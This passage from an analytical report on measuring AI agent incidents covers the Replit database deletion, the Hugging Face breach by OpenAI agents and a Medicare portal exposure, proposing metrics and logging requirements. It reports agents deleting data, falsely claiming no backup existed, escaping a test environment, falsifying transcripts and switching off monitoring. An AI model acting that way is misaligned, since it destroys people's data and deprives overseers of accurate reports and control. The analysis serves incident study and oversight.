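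The immediate damage is clearer here than in the other two incidents. The agent destroyed every record in the database, so the corrupted ratio is 100% if we count records. It could be tiny if we count steps in the agent's run, since a single command can empty a database. Neither figure includes the pages, reports or messages that relied on the data while it was missing.

The severity score of 95 shows the danger of grading a failure before anyone knows whether it is reversible. The agent scored the loss as permanent, but it turned out to be temporary. A model judge that read only the conversation up to that point would probably have made the same mistake, because the transcript contained a confident statement that no backup existed. The evaluator needs a check that doesn't depend on the agent, such as inspecting the backup system directly.

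The false statement may also have lengthened the recovery. If a person believes that a rollback is impossible, the time before they try it counts towards the outage. Suppose the deletion happened at 10:00, the user tried the rollback at 16:00 and the data was back at 16:01. The repair would have taken one minute, but the recovery latency would be 361 minutes. According to the public posts, the whole episode took place within a few days, but an exact figure would require the times of the deletion, the first rollback attempt and the verified restoration.

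A full account of the loss would also require the age of the backup, because even a successful rollback can't restore records added after the last usable copy. Replit would have had to compare the contents of the records before and after to confirm that everything had returned, because a count of 1,206 executives would be the same even if half of the entries were out of date.

The attacker's economics are undefined here because there was no attacker and nobody took the data. A report should leave this measure blank, since entering zero would suggest that someone had tried to profit and failed.

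### Disclosure is a separate clock

In all three cases, people learned of the incident on a different date from its repair. The order in which they learned also varied.

| | Hugging Face breach | Medicare portal | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm began | 11 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 | July 2025 |
| Company behind the agent knew its agent was responsible | After about 9 days | After 44–74 days | Within days |
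| Affected party knew | Within about 5 days | After 84 days at most | Soon after the deletion |
| Repair | Servers rebuilt, end date not in the disclosure | Reading can't be reversed | Rollback worked, exact time unclear |

Hugging Face had begun its repairs before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A score that used the date of OpenAI's announcement, 21 July, as the end of the incident would make Hugging Face's response look slower than it was. For the Medicare portal, using the notification date would make the exposure look shorter than it was if the route to the files was still open on 10 September.

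An average disclosure time has the same weakness as an average recovery time, since it leaves out incidents that nobody has publicly disclosed. According to California's complaint, OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80. If so, only about a third had a public disclosure date. IBTimes UK notes that the larger number doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and that the allegations are unproven. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

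The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent left its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. Reporting only the detection time would make the response look much faster than it was.

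### What the logs would have had to record

Most of the missing numbers are simple facts that someone could have recorded at the time. To measure spread, the log should record when each agent or system receives a message or result and when it acts on it. It should also record how many agents and systems could have received it, so that investigators can calculate the share it reached. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files, but they had to sort them by topic afterwards and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. Recording which message led to each action would have replaced some of that guesswork, though an agent's own account of its reasons could be wrong.

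For recovery, the log should record the same four timestamps as in the expense example for each affected item. One set of times for the whole incident can't show that, on the same day, a password may have been cancelled while a server was still running and a file had not been deleted. The log should also record alerts that someone examined and dismissed, such as the one on 27 June, and why they were dismissed.

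For the economic analysis, the log should record the computing cost of every run, including failed attempts. It should also record who controlled the agent and whether anyone received money or data. If nobody did, the evaluator can leave the break-even value undefined and still report the victim's loss.

The agents must not be able to change any of these records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined, though only on a small scale. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions includes only those it could recover. The evaluator should describe any count taken from such logs as a lower limit.

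OpenAI's plan for future incidents would assign responsibility for stopping agents, notifying affected parties and approving the return to normal operation. If OpenAI records the time of each decision, investigators can calculate the disclosure time and the recovery time separately.
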